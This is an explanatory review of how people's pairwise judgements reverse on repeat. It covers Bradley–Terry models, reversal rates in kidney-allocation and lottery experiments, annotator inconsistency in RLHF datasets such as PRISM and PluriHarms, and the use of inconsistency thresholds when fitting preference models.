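# Inconsistent human pairwise judgements and the use of an inconsistency threshold in learning preferences

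## Pairwise comparisons, hidden costs and the meaning of inconsistency

In a pairwise comparison, a person judges which of two options is better, such as which of two soups tastes nicer or which of two chatbot replies is more useful. Researchers use these comparisons to measure things that have no natural unit, such as taste or helpfulness. They then fit a preference model, a statistical model that gives every option a number and uses the numbers to predict which option people prefer. Psychologists and food scientists have used this method for decades, and AI developers now use it to train chatbots.

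People who compare the same two options twice often choose differently the second time, especially when the options are close in value. Anyone fitting a preference model to these answers therefore has to decide how much weight to give each one. One method sets an inconsistency threshold, which is the minimum difference in value between two options for an answer about them to count in full.

### From choices to costs

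In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the psychologist Louis Thurstone built an early theory of comparisons on the fact that one observer gives different answers about the same pair of objects on different occasions. He concluded that the impression an object makes on the observer fluctuates around a most common value, and he defined a scale on which these fluctuations follow a normal distribution. The distance between two objects on that scale follows from how often the observer puts one above the other. The objects are close together if that share is near 50% and far apart if it is near 100%.

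In 1952 Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry proposed a model with a simpler formula. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) traces it back to Ernst Zermelo, who worked it out for chess in the 1920s, and describes the 1952 version as an independent rediscovery. Thurstone's model and the Bradley–Terry model use differently shaped curves to turn distances into probabilities, but *Paired Comparisons* (Bradley, 1982) reports that they give very similar results in practice.

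In the Bradley–Terry model every option has a latent cost, an unobserved number that is lower for better options. (Many authors work with a utility or a reward, which is the same thing with the sign reversed.) The cost difference *d* is the absolute gap between the latent costs of the two options in a comparison. The noise scale *s* is the size of the random variation in a person's answers, in the same units as cost. The person chooses the better option with probability

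p = 1 / (1 + exp(−d/s))

Equivalently, the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), equal d/s. Two options of equal cost give p = 0.5, and p approaches 1 as the cost difference grows relative to the noise.

For example, a commuter's cost for a journey might be the fare plus 0.5 euros per minute of travel, with a noise scale of 2 euros. A bus with a fare of 5 euros takes 30 minutes, so its cost is 20 euros. A train with a fare of 9 euros takes 20 minutes, so its cost is 19 euros. A taxi with a fare of 22 euros takes 10 minutes, so its cost is 27 euros. The train's cost is 1 euro lower than the bus's, so the commuter picks the train over the bus with probability 1/(1 + exp(−0.5)), or 0.62. The bus's cost is 7 euros lower than the taxi's, so the commuter picks the bus over the taxi with probability 0.97.

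An analyst sees only the choices and has to infer the costs from them. If the commuter took the train over the bus in 62 comparisons out of 100, the log-odds are ln(62/38), about 0.49, and multiplying by the noise scale *s* gives an estimated cost difference of 0.98 euros. With many options, the analyst searches for the costs that make the observed choices most probable. Only differences enter the formula, so adding the same constant to every option's score does not change the choice probabilities (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026, *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*). Choices alone also don't determine the unit, because doubling both *d* and *s* gives the same *p*. Here the fare supplies the unit. When nothing does, analysts usually leave *s* out of the formula, which means measuring value in multiples of the noise scale.

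The method needs some inconsistency to work. If a commuter took the train every time, their choices would show that the train was better, but not by how much, and the estimated gap would grow without limit. To rule this out, Hamilton and colleagues require that, however one divides the options into two groups, each group includes an option that has won at least one comparison against an option in the other.

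### Why people compare instead of scoring

In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) found that comparing two items was faster and gave fewer errors than giving each a number. This held in all seven tasks they ran on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, with 100 people for each task. Some people gave a number for each item, such as the distance between two cities, and the others decided which of two items had the larger number. The researchers then put the numerical answers in order and checked how often the order was wrong. For city distances, it was wrong 46% of the time, against 17% for direct comparisons, and the median time for the task was 305 seconds with numbers and 84 seconds with comparisons. The margin was sometimes small. For advertising taglines, where no correct answer exists and "error" meant disagreement between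 answers, the error rate was 31% with numbers and 29% with comparisons.

A likely reason is that people use numerical scales differently, so one person's 4 is another's 3. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had 15 experts judge the same Chinese paintings both by rating them and by comparing them. Kendall's W, which measures agreement from 0 to 1, was 0.795 for the rankings from comparisons and 0.697 for those from ratings.

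Comparisons have drawbacks, however. Each yields only one bit of information, and Shah and colleagues conclude that comparisons outperform scores only where the noise in the comparisons is low enough. Comparisons also do not show whether either option is good. Zhao and colleagues had to bring back the ratings on which their experts agreed to place the paintings on a scale from 1 to 5.

The best-known current use of comparisons is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains an AI system against a preference model. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of one- to two-second clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and asked which was better. They fitted a Bradley–Terry model to the answers and trained the system to do what the model scored highly. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human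 Feedback* (2025) describes the version for chatbots in three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow a user's questions. They then collect comparisons of responses from annotators, who are paid or recruited to make them, and fit a preference model, called a reward model in this field. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its responses receive higher rewards. RLHF is now one of several stages in training a chatbot, along with imitating good answers and practising on problems whose solutions a computer can check. Annotators often mark how strongly they prefer a response, but according to Lambert, developers commonly keep only which response was preferred when they train the reward model.

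### The reversal rate and the accuracy ceiling

A reversal is a different choice by the same person when the same comparison comes up again. The Bradley–Terry model predicts how often reversals should happen. Suppose that the two answers are independent, so that the first has no influence on the second. The person may choose the better option first and the worse one second, with probability p(1 − p), or the worse one first and the better one second, with the same probability. The reversal rate, the probability that the two answers differ, is the sum:

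reversal rate = 2p(1 − p)

For the train and the bus this comes to 47%, close to the 50% of pure coin-flipping. For the bus and the taxi it is about 6%. Values in between, for the same noise scale of 2 euros, show how gradually the rate falls:

| Cost difference (euros) | Probability of choosing the better option | Reversal rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 62% | 47% |
| 2 | 73% | 39% |
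| 4 | 88% | 21% |
| 7 | 97% | 6% |

The formula assumes that the answers are independent. Someone who remembers their first answer and repeats it will reverse less often than the formula predicts, so their answers will look more dependable than they are. A reversal rate well above 50% would also contradict the model, since no value of p gives a rate above 50%.

The formula also implies that errors vanish as the cost difference grows, which may not be true of real people. Christiano and colleagues thought this unrealistic and assumed a 10% chance that a person answers at random, however obvious the choice. Someone answering at random would still choose the better option half the time, so p can rise no higher than 95%, and the reversal rate can fall no lower than 9.5%.

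The probability p is also the highest accuracy that any model can reach on a comparison. A model that always predicts the better option is right whenever the person picks it, which happens with probability p. Always predicting the worse option gives an accuracy of 1 − p, and switching between the two predictions gives an accuracy somewhere in between. Even with the exact costs, nobody can predict the commuter's choice between train and bus more than 62% of the time. On a test set with equal numbers of train–bus and bus–taxi questions, the highest possible accuracy is the average of 62% and 97%, about 80%.

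This ceiling applies to predicting single answers. A model with the right costs still identifies the better option every time, and its 38% of misses on the train and the bus are occasions when the commuter chose against their own costs. The ceiling is also higher than the rate at which people repeat their own answers. Two of the commuter's answers about the train and the bus match only 53% of the time because both are noisy, whereas a perfect model's prediction is compared with only one noisy answer. A model can therefore predict people's answers more reliably than people repeat them.

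### Four things called inconsistency

Reversals are one of four things that researchers call inconsistency, and the reversal-rate formula applies only to them. *Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) calls such changes over time "variability" and distinguishes them from preferences that break the logical rules of rational choice, because a person can want different things at different moments without being illogical.

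A person can also give conflicting answers to comparisons that are similar but not identical. The commuter picks the train at 9 euros over the bus, then picks the bus a week later, when the train costs 8.80. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) counts such conflicts between one annotator's ratings of similar items. The count depends on what the researcher treats as similar. The similarity measure may miss a detail that was a good reason for the second answer, so conflicts between similar questions are weaker evidence of noise than reversals on the same question.

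Choices are circular when a person prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Noise alone often produces circular choices, although they look like a worse failing than reversals because no set of costs can put three options in that order. If three journeys cost 19, 20 and 21 euros and the noise scale is 2 euros, a commuter who answers each comparison once will give circular answers about 21% of the time. If the three journeys are equally good, the figure is 25%.

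A circle in the majority of repeated choices is more telling, because the Bradley–Terry model rules it out. Under the model, the option with the lower hidden cost should win most of the time in every pair. Even so, the person may not be confused. Regenwetter and colleagues describe a student who repeatedly offers his advisor a choice of two meeting places. She picks the alumni center over the library in 20 cases out of 30, the library over the coffee shop in 20 out of 30, and the coffee shop over the alumni center in 20 out of 30. She teaches in a different building on each of three days and always picks the place closest to her, so each choice follows a clear ranking and the circle appears only in the totals.

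Each place won 30 of its 60 comparisons, so a Bradley–Terry model of the advisor's choices would assign all three the same cost and give each option in a pair an even chance. With the day of the week as an extra input, the model could predict every choice. Regenwetter and colleagues reanalysed data from many studies on circular preferences, allowing for shifting rankings like hers, and found no more violations than chance would produce.

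Disagreement between people does not make any of them inconsistent, but it can look like noise when their judgements are pooled. Bradley gives an example from his 1952 paper with Terry, in which two judges tasted roast pork from pigs raised on three diets and compared each pair of diets five times. The first judge disliked diet 1 and chose it in one of its ten comparisons, while the second liked it best and chose it in seven. The model's separate estimates for each judge imply that the first would pick diet 1 over diet 3 about 10% of the time and the second about 76% of the time. The estimate from the pooled data is 43%, which an analyst without the separate results would mistake for the judgements of someone who can barely tell the two diets apart.

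Thurstone thought he could safely extend his law from one observer to a group, provided that prejudices for or against particular features did not split the group. Some current methods for AI training do not separate differences in taste between annotators from inconsistency within one annotator. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) estimates one true preference for each comparison and scores annotators by how often they match it. An annotator with steady but unusual taste would get a low reliability score, even if they never reversed a choice.

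### What a threshold is for

An inconsistency threshold is the cost difference below which an analyst treats an answer as too unreliable to use at full weight. A comparison below the threshold is called a close comparison. In the journey example, any threshold between 1 and 7 euros makes train against bus a close comparison, but not bus against taxi. The exact choice depends on the noise scale and on how many reversals the analyst will accept.

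When two options are close, a person's choice between them is little better than a coin flip, but in the data it looks the same as a choice between options that clearly differ. An inconsistency threshold is meant to keep a preference model from learning these chance answers as if they were preferences.

Other papers use versions of this idea under other names. *Robust Active Preference Elicitation* (2020) describes a recommender system that learns a user's tastes from comparisons. The system allows that the user may pick the item he or she values less, but only when the two are nearly equal in value. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of chatbots that remember facts about their users, sets the threshold by what participants reported instead of by an estimated cost. It kept only the pairs in which a participant had called one response "much better", because "slightly better" choices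 were less consistent when participants repeated the comparisons three days later.

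## How often people reverse their choice between the same two options

Researchers measure reversals by asking a person the same question twice, with enough time or enough other questions in between for the person to forget the first answer. In these experiments people almost never reverse easy choices, but they reverse roughly 20% to 30% of harder ones. That figure depends on the task, the time between the two answers and how the researchers calculate it.

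### Choosing who should get a kidney

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. Participants were recruited online for up to ten sessions of 60 comparisons over two weeks. Six comparisons appeared in every session, once per session in the first study and twice in the second. The researchers shuffled the order of the patients and of their features to make these repeats hard to recognise. They analysed only people who had answered at least half of the questions, which left 19 in the first study and 52 in the second.

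Three of the six comparisons had an obvious answer. In one, patient A would gain 20 years of life and be able to work 30 hours a week, while patient B, who was morbidly obese, would gain ten years and be unable to work. Participants chose patient A 99.7% of the time. The other three comparisons were controversial. In one, patient A was underweight, had an elderly dependent, had waited five years for a kidney, and would gain ten years of life and work 20 hours a week. Patient B was obese, had no dependents, had waited three years, and would gain 20 years of life and work 40 hours a week. Participants chose patient A 53% of the time.

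The researchers measured response stability, the share of times a person gave their more frequent answer to a repeated comparison. Someone who picks the same patient in eight of ten showings has a stability of 80%. In the second study, average stability was between 99.0% and 99.6% for the obvious comparisons and between 85.8% and 87.9% for the controversial ones. In the first study, which described patients by four features instead of five, stability on the comparisons meant to be controversial was higher, at 90% to 95%. Individual stability on the controversial comparisons in the second study ranged from 50% to 100%, and only 5 of the 52 participants gave the same answer every time to all six repeated comparisons.

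Few of these changes were slips. In the second study, participants had to confirm each choice, and they went back to correct it in less than 2% of trials. Haste is also an unlikely cause, because people took longer when they went against their usual choice. For the underweight and the obese patient, these answers took an average of 13.7 seconds, compared with 9.1 for the usual ones.

### From stability to a reversal rate

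Stability, how often a person gives their usual answer, is higher than the chance that two of their answers match. If stability is 86%, the reversal-rate formula 2p(1 − p) gives 2 × 0.86 × 0.14, or 24%, so two answers match only 76% of the time.

An average stability of 86% across a group implies fewer reversals than that. If one person has a stability of 100% and another 72%, their average is 86%, but the first never reverses and the second does so 40% of the time, so the average reversal rate is 20%. In general, if *m* is the average stability and *v* is its variance between people,

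average reversal rate = 2(m(1 − m) − v)

In the second kidney study, the standard deviation of stability was about 14 percentage points for each of the three controversial comparisons. Allowing for this variation lowers their implied reversal rates from 21–24% to 17–20%.

A second error makes stability look too high when each person gives only a few answers, because the analyst decides which answer is the usual one after seeing them all. A person who answers once has a stability of 100% by definition. Someone who answers twice by flipping a coin has a stability of 100% if the flips match and 50% if they differ. Each happens half the time, so the average is 75%. The table shows the average stability a researcher would measure for three people who differ in how often they really give their usual answer.

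| Answers per person | True stability 50% | True stability 70% | True stability 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 79% | 91% |
| 4 | 69% | 75% | 90% |
| 6 | 66% | 73% | 90% |
| 10 | 62% | 71% | 90% |
| 20 | 59% | 70% | 90% |

The error is largest for people who are close to guessing, so it most understates inconsistency in close comparisons, where people are most inconsistent. Researchers can avoid it by counting the pairs of answers that differ. Ten answers that split eight to two form 45 pairs, of which 16 differ, so the estimated reversal rate is 36%. Putting a stability of 80% into the formula gives only 32%. Multiplying the formula's result by n/(n − 1), where *n* is the number of answers, corrects the error. Most participants in the second kidney study saw each repeated comparison between 10 and 20 times, so the correction raises the estimates for the controversial comparisons to between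 18% and 23%. For the obvious comparisons, the reversal rate is at most about 2%.

### Choices between lotteries

For decades, economists have asked people to choose between the same two lotteries more than once. They use lotteries because they can state the prizes and probabilities exactly and pay people according to what they choose. *Calibration of Quantum Decision Theory* (Kovalenko, Vincent and colleagues, 2023) analysed the answers of 142 people in Berlin who chose one lottery from each of 91 pairs, then did so again about two weeks later. The average participant reversed slightly more than 29% of their choices. According to the paper's review, earlier studies mostly found rates between 20% and 30%, with some tasks close to 50%.

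In Spicer, Mullett and Sanborn's *Repeated risky choices become more consistent with themselves but not expected value* (2024), 155 people made the same choices between lotteries four times in one session, and 28 others made a different set of choices twelve times over three days. A person's two answers to the same question differed 19% of the time in the first experiment and 24% in the second. The researchers had already removed people who often picked a plainly worse lottery, so careless participants do not explain these figures. To test whether the preceding questions influence an answer, they repeated some rounds in the same order and others in a different order. The order made no difference to how often people reversed their choices.

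The choices of a group are much steadier than those of its members. In the Berlin data, the lottery that most people preferred changed in only 4 of the 91 pairs. Kovalenko and colleagues then predicted reversals from the group's answers alone, using the share of people who chose a lottery as p in the formula 2p(1 − p). The predictions followed the general pattern but were too high, especially for pairs that split the group almost evenly. This is probably because people differ in their tastes, and those differences look like noise when answers are pooled, as they did with the two judges of roast pork.

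This mistake can be large. In the kidney data, the 53–47 split between the underweight and the obese patient would imply a reversal rate of 50%, but the participants' own repeated answers imply a rate of about 20%.

### Reversals and the size of the cost difference

An inconsistency threshold makes sense only if reversals are concentrated in close comparisons. Boerstler and colleagues tested this by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to each participant's answers, which gave every patient a priority score (the negative of a latent cost). On the controversial comparisons in the second study, participants whose scores for the two patients were further apart gave more stable answers, with a rank correlation of 0.54. However, the scores were fitted to all of a participant's answers, including those to the repeated comparisons. Switching between two patients pulls their fitted scores together, so part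 of the correlation comes from the fitting method itself.

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, avoided this problem in a larger study of the same kind. They analysed 404 people who had completed three to five sessions of 60 kidney comparisons, with six comparisons repeated twice in every session. To calculate how difficult a repeated comparison was for a given person, they used only that person's answers to the other comparisons. From these they estimated a weight for each of eight features, such as years of life gained or time on the waiting list. The difficulty of choosing between patients A and B is then

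difficulty = −|Σ wᵢ(Aᵢ − Bᵢ)|

where wᵢ is the person's weight on feature *i*, and Aᵢ and Bᵢ are the values of that feature for the two patients. This is the estimated cost difference, in multiples of the noise scale, with a minus sign in front. A difficulty of zero is therefore a coin flip, and more negative values mean easier choices.

Between 6% and 20% of answers, depending on the comparison, departed from the person's usual choice. If everyone were equally stable, the reversal rates would be about 11% to 32%. These figures are rough because people varied in stability and each gave only six to ten answers per comparison. In a regression that allowed for differences between people and between comparisons, each extra unit of difficulty lowered stability by 4.3 percentage points. Stability was also lower for people who spread their attention over more features or took longer to answer.

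The 4.3 points are an average over a curve. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability of choosing the better option rises by 23 points as the cost difference grows from zero to one noise unit, but by only about one point between four and five units. A threshold therefore has to work on the steep part of the curve, where a small error in the estimated difference greatly changes the expected reliability.

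The hardest two of the six comparisons were more complex than the easiest two, as well as closer. In the easiest two, one feature favoured one patient and seven favoured the other, while in the hardest two, four features favoured each. *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024) reports that inconsistency rises more than fourfold, from about 5%, as trade-offs become harder.

The evidence from lotteries is more mixed. Spicer and colleagues found that people answered more consistently when the lotteries' expected values (their average payouts) were further apart. The effect was clear in their first experiment, but in the second a standard significance test supported it while a Bayesian analysis favoured no effect. Expected value is also a crude measure of how close two lotteries are in appeal, since a cautious person may strongly prefer the safer of two with the same average payout.

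Agranov and Ortoleva (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, doubt that reversals are errors. They asked participants to choose between pairs of lotteries, repeating each question three times with other questions in between, and 90% changed their answer to at least one question. When they asked questions three times in a row and told participants about the repetition, 71% still changed at least one answer. Most of these people said they had done so deliberately, often to hedge their bets. Almost all changes occurred when neither lottery was clearly better, but Agranov and Ortoleva concluded that differences in expected utility, a measure of value that allows for attitudes to risk, explained little of the variation.

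In *Why Is Choice Stochastic?*, Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and colleagues (2025) trace that conclusion to the choice of questions. The hard questions had very small utility differences and the easy ones had large differences, with nothing in between, so once each question was labelled as hard or easy, the utility difference explained almost nothing more. In a new experiment with 57 pairs of lotteries, they estimated each person's utilities from 20 pairs and examined reversals on the other 37, most of which had intermediate differences. People were less consistent when they were closer to indifference. When they restricted the analysis to seven of the original pairs, the effect of the utility difference disappeared again, as it should if their explanation is right.

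They also let people openly leave a decision to chance. The mixtures people asked for did not match the proportions in their repeated choices, which counts against deliberate hedging as the main cause of reversals. In another of their experiments, participants paid for a coin flip only 4.5% of the time, and 165 of 221 never did. Some people do hedge, though. A person who wants some of each option and remembers their first answer will pick the other option the second time, so their reversal rate can exceed the Bradley–Terry model's 50% limit. Spacing out the repeats and not announcing them makes this alternation less likely.

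### Asking again about choices that do not fit

Kingsley (2006), in *Preference Uncertainty, Preference Refinement and Paired Comparison Choice Experiments*, analysed data that Peterson and Brown had collected from 327 students at Colorado State University. Each student made 155 choices among ten goods, such as a restaurant meal or a new wildlife refuge, and eleven sums of money from $1 to $700. No pair came up twice in this part of the experiment, so there were no reversals to count. To find suspicious choices to go back to, the researchers ranked each student's options by how often the student had chosen them and flagged the choices that went against the ranking, which were 7% of the total. Simulations suggested that about 72% of the choices flagged by this method are real inconsistencies.

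Flagged choices became much rarer as the gap in the ranking grew. Kingsley's estimates imply that, halfway through the session, a student had about a 23% chance of making a flagged choice between two private goods if one had won only one more comparison than the other. The chance was about 5% with a gap of five wins and well under 1% with a gap of ten. Some of this pattern is automatic, because each choice counts towards the ranking, so choosing the option with fewer wins narrows the gap.

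After the 155 choices, each student repeated all their flagged comparisons and ten unflagged ones, without knowing that this part had begun. The students reversed 61% of the flagged choices and 9% of the unflagged ones. A rate above 50% for the flagged choices is consistent with the Bradley–Terry model because the researchers selected these choices because they went against the student's own ranking. If the ranking is right, a fresh answer will usually go the other way. If the ten unflagged comparisons were typical, these rates imply that the students would have reversed about 13% of all their choices.

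Students were less likely to correct a flagged choice when it contradicted a wide gap in the ranking. Kingsley expected the opposite, because such a choice looks most like a mistake. One possible reason is that some of these choices were real preferences that a single ranking could not represent, like those of the advisor who picks a different meeting place depending on the day. An answer that contradicts a large estimated cost difference may therefore be a sign that the estimate is wrong.

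### Noise and changes of mind

A person may also reverse a choice because their preferences have changed. In that case the later answer is a better guide to what they want now, and an analyst who treats the two answers as equally noisy loses that information. If preferences drift, answers should match less often as the time between them grows. Spicer and colleagues found this pattern in both of their lottery experiments.

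Keswani and colleagues looked for drift in the kidney choices by fitting a separate model to each person's answers from each session. They compared the models' predictions on 10,000 random pairs of patients and corrected for chance agreement. Models from sessions further apart in time agreed less, but the correlation was weak, at −0.12. Five sessions took about eight days on average, so these results provide little evidence about changes over months or years.

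Boerstler and colleagues had made a similar comparison in the smaller study. Models of the same person from different sessions agreed on about 80% of comparisons, only slightly more than the 73% to 75% for models of different people. Some of the disagreement between sessions arises because each model learns from only 60 answers. To measure this effect, the researchers simulated participants who followed fixed rules without error. The session models for these simulated participants agreed 88% to 89% of the time. The researchers took the remaining gap as evidence that real participants changed how they decided, but it could also be noise. If a person's preferences never changed but they sometimes gave the wrong answer, their session models would also agree less often than those of the error-free participants.

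Inconsistent people were harder to predict. Keswani and colleagues measured the stability of each participant's repeated answers and session models, then compared the 153 people who were below the median on both measures with the 147 who were above it on both. When they fitted a neural-network version of the Bradley–Terry model to each person's answers, its error rate on held-out answers was 16 percentage points higher for the less stable group. The gap was 5 points for a language model trained on everyone's answers together, although this model made more errors overall. Part of the gap is unavoidable, because noisier answers limit how accurate any model can be.

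Better evidence for change comes from training a model on one session and testing it on later ones. For the unstable group, the model's error rate rose with the number of questions since training. The rise was statistically significant in three of four cases and just short of significance in the fourth. Constant noise would have kept the error rate the same, so either these people's preferences changed or their answers became noisier as the study went on.

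### Practice and warnings

Practice usually makes people more consistent. Kingsley estimated the noise in the students' valuations in dollars, because many of their choices were between a good and a sum of money. For private goods, the standard deviation fell from about $508 at the first choice to $234 at the tenth and $205 at the last. For public goods, it fell from $704 to $403 and then to $372. These amounts overstate one person's noise, because the model treated each good as worth the same to every student and so counted differences in taste as noise. The decline is more informative, and almost all of it came within the first few choices. An analyst could therefore begin with a few practice questions and discard the answers.

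Bureš, Ponce and colleagues (2019), in *The effect of trial repetition and problem size*, tested the combined effect of practice and a warning about inconsistency. In the study, 107 students compared criteria for choosing a car, such as price and maximum speed, and rated how much more important one was than the other on a scale up to 9. Each student did this for sets of three to ten criteria, in three rounds. Before the second round, the researchers explained inconsistency and asked the students to minimise it. They measured how well each student's answers fit together, not how often students reversed a choice. For example, if price is twice as important as speed and speed is three times as important as colour, price should be six times as important as colour.

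Between the first and third rounds, inconsistency generally fell for sets of three to five criteria and rose for sets of six to ten. The warning may have helped only where students could keep track of all their answers. Fatigue is another explanation, because a round contained 164 comparisons and the largest sets came last. Every student heard the warning, so the experiment cannot separate its effect from that of repetition.

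People can become more consistent without making better choices. In the first experiment by Spicer and colleagues, participants chose the lottery with the higher expected value less often as the rounds went on, even as they repeated their choices more. In the second, there was no clear change in how often they chose it. In both experiments, participants moved towards simple, cautious rules, such as avoiding the lottery with the worst possible outcome. Similarly, the most stable participants in the study by Keswani and colleagues relied on fewer features of the patients over time. They may have worked out what mattered to them or grown tired of weighing eight features, and either could produce a low reversal rate.

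## Inconsistent judgements in the data that train AI systems

AI training datasets rarely contain deliberate repeats like those in the kidney and lottery experiments, so to measure annotators' consistency, researchers have to search existing data for near-repeats or bring some annotators back for a second round. Both kinds of study report frequent contradictions. However, the best-known figures also include judgements that reasonably differ because the items differ, and the retests are small.

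### Near-repeats in two sets of ratings

In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues searched two public datasets for similar items that the same person had rated. Both datasets contain ratings on a scale of about 100 points, not pairwise choices.

The first dataset, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), covers 8,011 conversations between 1,500 people and 21 language models. Participants wrote an opening message, received answers from up to four models, and rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". They then continued with the model they had rated highest, rating two of its answers per turn. For the second dataset, *PluriHarms* (2026), Li, Mire and colleagues asked 100 people how harmful it would be for an AI system to answer each of 150 requests. The researchers deliberately chose many borderline requests.

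To find similar items, Ghafouri and colleagues used a language model that gives texts of similar meaning similar lists of numbers. They required a similarity of at least 0.9 (out of 1) in PRISM. In PluriHarms, where nobody rated the same request twice, they accepted 0.7. They called a pair inconsistent if one person's two scores differed by 15 points or more, which was true of 136 of 683 pairs (19.9%) in PRISM and 240 of 673 (35.7%) in PluriHarms.

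They chose 15 points because it was roughly one standard deviation of the differences within pairs, and they report that cut-offs of 10 or 20 points lead to similar conclusions. Setting the threshold this way partly determines how many pairs exceed it. If the differences follow a normal distribution around zero, 32% of them exceed one standard deviation in either direction, however reliable the raters are.

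The 15-point cut-off also differs from an inconsistency threshold, which applies to the cost difference between two options. Unstable ratings reverse choices mainly when the options are close. Suppose a person's two scores for the same answer differ randomly, with a standard deviation of 15 points, and the person chooses between answers by comparing such scores. If the typical scores of two answers are 5 points apart, the person will reverse the choice 47% of the time when asked again. The rate falls to 27% for answers 15 points apart and 4% for answers 30 points apart.

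### Which pairs the rates include

The 673 pairs in PluriHarms come from only seven pairs of requests, each rated by 90 to 100 people. Ghafouri and colleagues judged three of the seven to be equivalent and four to differ in substance. In one of these four, the first request was about how a school records grades, and the second was about what personal details it keeps about its pupils. The second is more intrusive, and its average harm score was 51, against 28 for the first. By the researchers' later classification, about 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" pairs reflected differences in substance, in the direction they expected.

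The three equivalent pairs give a better estimate. People's two scores for these pairs differed by more than 15 points in 29% of cases and by more than 30 points in 17%. In the most extreme case, one person gave 100 and 0 to two requests for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls.

The PRISM figure has a similar problem, because only 65 of its 136 inconsistent pairs had identical answers from the models. In the other 71, the person may have noticed a real difference. The paper does not give the number of identical answers among all 683 pairs, so the inconsistency rate for exact repeats is unknown.

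An appendix reports a much higher inconsistency rate for PRISM, about 55%, from a pool of 43,933 pairs. This pool probably matches items by the user's message but not by the answer. Four answers to one opening message form six pairs, so the 8,011 conversations could supply up to 48,066 pairs, close to the size of the pool. If so, most of the "inconsistent" pairs reflect someone liking one model's answer at least 15 points more than another's, as they were invited to do. The paper's figure for the median PRISM annotator, who was inconsistent on 56% of pairs, probably comes from this wider pool too.

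### Four explanations for a changed rating

Ghafouri and colleagues then took the 44 inconsistent pairs in PRISM in which the message, the answer and the model were all the same. The scores differed by 35 points on average. The researchers sorted the pairs into four categories, which they drew from research on surveys and decision-making:

| Category | Meaning | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
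| Non-attitude | The person has no preference but answers because the task requires it | 25 | A standard reply to "Hello", scored 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | The person forms a judgement on the spot, based on whatever comes to mind | 14 | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact | The person misreads the answer or the task | 4 | A reply that only repeated the user's words, scored 47 and 1 |
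| Genuine but uncrystallised preference | The person cares about the subject but has no settled view | 1 | A reply that agreed with a political statement, scored 63 and 85 |

The idea of a non-attitude goes back to the political scientist Philip Converse, who reported in 1964 that people's answers to the same political questions at different times were only weakly related. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend that developers discard non-attitudes or give them less weight, ask better questions where people construct their preferences, and fix the task where people misread it. They recommend training on genuine preferences, including ones that differ between people.

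The researchers could not observe what the raters were thinking, so they inferred the category from the content. They classed all 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings and thanks, as non-attitudes, reasoning that nobody could have a real preference about them. They present the link between content and category as support for their scheme, but they had used content to help assign the categories. They acknowledge that other researchers might classify some cases differently. They also examined only inconsistent ratings, so the 57% share of non-attitudes does not apply to the whole dataset.

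Some of the 44 cases may simply reflect careless rating. After the opening turn, PRISM participants rated two answers from the same model at a time, and these could occasionally be identical. Someone who rated only one of them carefully would appear to have changed their mind.

### Harm labels that flip

Ghafouri and colleagues also tested whether inconsistency affects the majority view of what is harmful. Since PluriHarms has no repeats, they used an indirect measure. Three language models sorted the requests into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and the researchers kept only the labels on which all three agreed. For each person and each theme with at least five rated requests, they calculated

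inconsistency ratio = variance of the person's ratings within the theme / average variance of random sets of that person's ratings

The random sets contain as many ratings as the theme does. A ratio of 1 means the person's scores vary as much within a theme as across unrelated requests. Most people had an average ratio below 1.

People below the median ratio rated requests as 13.2 points more harmful, on average, than people above it. In a simulation, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters for each request and took a majority vote, counting scores above 50 as votes for "harmful". They report that removing raters with high inconsistency changed the majority label for 18.6% of requests.

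The appendix suggests a smaller effect. The label flipped for 17 of 150 requests (11.3%) when the researchers replaced votes drawn from all raters with votes from only the more consistent half, and for 11 when they used only the less consistent half. The 18.6% appears to count both sets of flips (28 of 150), but only the first set shows the effect of removing inconsistent raters. Some labels on borderline requests would also flip if half the raters were removed at random, and the paper does not report how many.

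A high ratio may reflect careful judgement rather than unreliability. Requests within a theme such as self-harm range from mild to severe, so a rater who scores them from 20 to 100 by severity gets a higher ratio than one who scores them all near 100. That could explain part of the link between low ratios and high harm scores. The 18.6% is therefore weak evidence that unreliable answers distort harm labels, though it does show that the labels depend on which raters a developer keeps.

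Finding unreliable people in advance would be difficult because age, education, politics and psychological traits explained almost none of the variation in the ratio. The ratio differed more between themes than between people. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or reweighting annotators would produce a better reward model.

### Inattention and noise that averages out

Ghafouri and colleagues respond to the concern that annotators were careless by pointing out that inconsistencies remain among people who passed attention checks and answered clear-cut items consistently. But the checks in PluriHarms were light. Li and colleagues gave applicants a literacy test, which all 202 passed, and put two catch questions, meant to expose careless participants, in a questionnaire before the harm ratings. Someone could pass these checks and still lose concentration during the 150 ratings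 that followed. A better argument against carelessness is that large differences were much rarer on an easy pair. Only 5% of people gave scores more than 30 points apart to two harmless questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives, compared with 24% for the reactor requests and 22% for two questions about finding weaknesses in an app.

Another objection is that random errors cancel out when developers pool many answers. This happened with the app questions, where the average scores were 48 and 49 because people's individual differences almost completely cancelled out. The reactor requests averaged 80 and 65, and adding more raters would not close that gap, because most of the error, if it is one, goes in the same direction. A single researcher decided which pairs were equivalent, so the raters may have had a reason to treat the two reactor requests differently.

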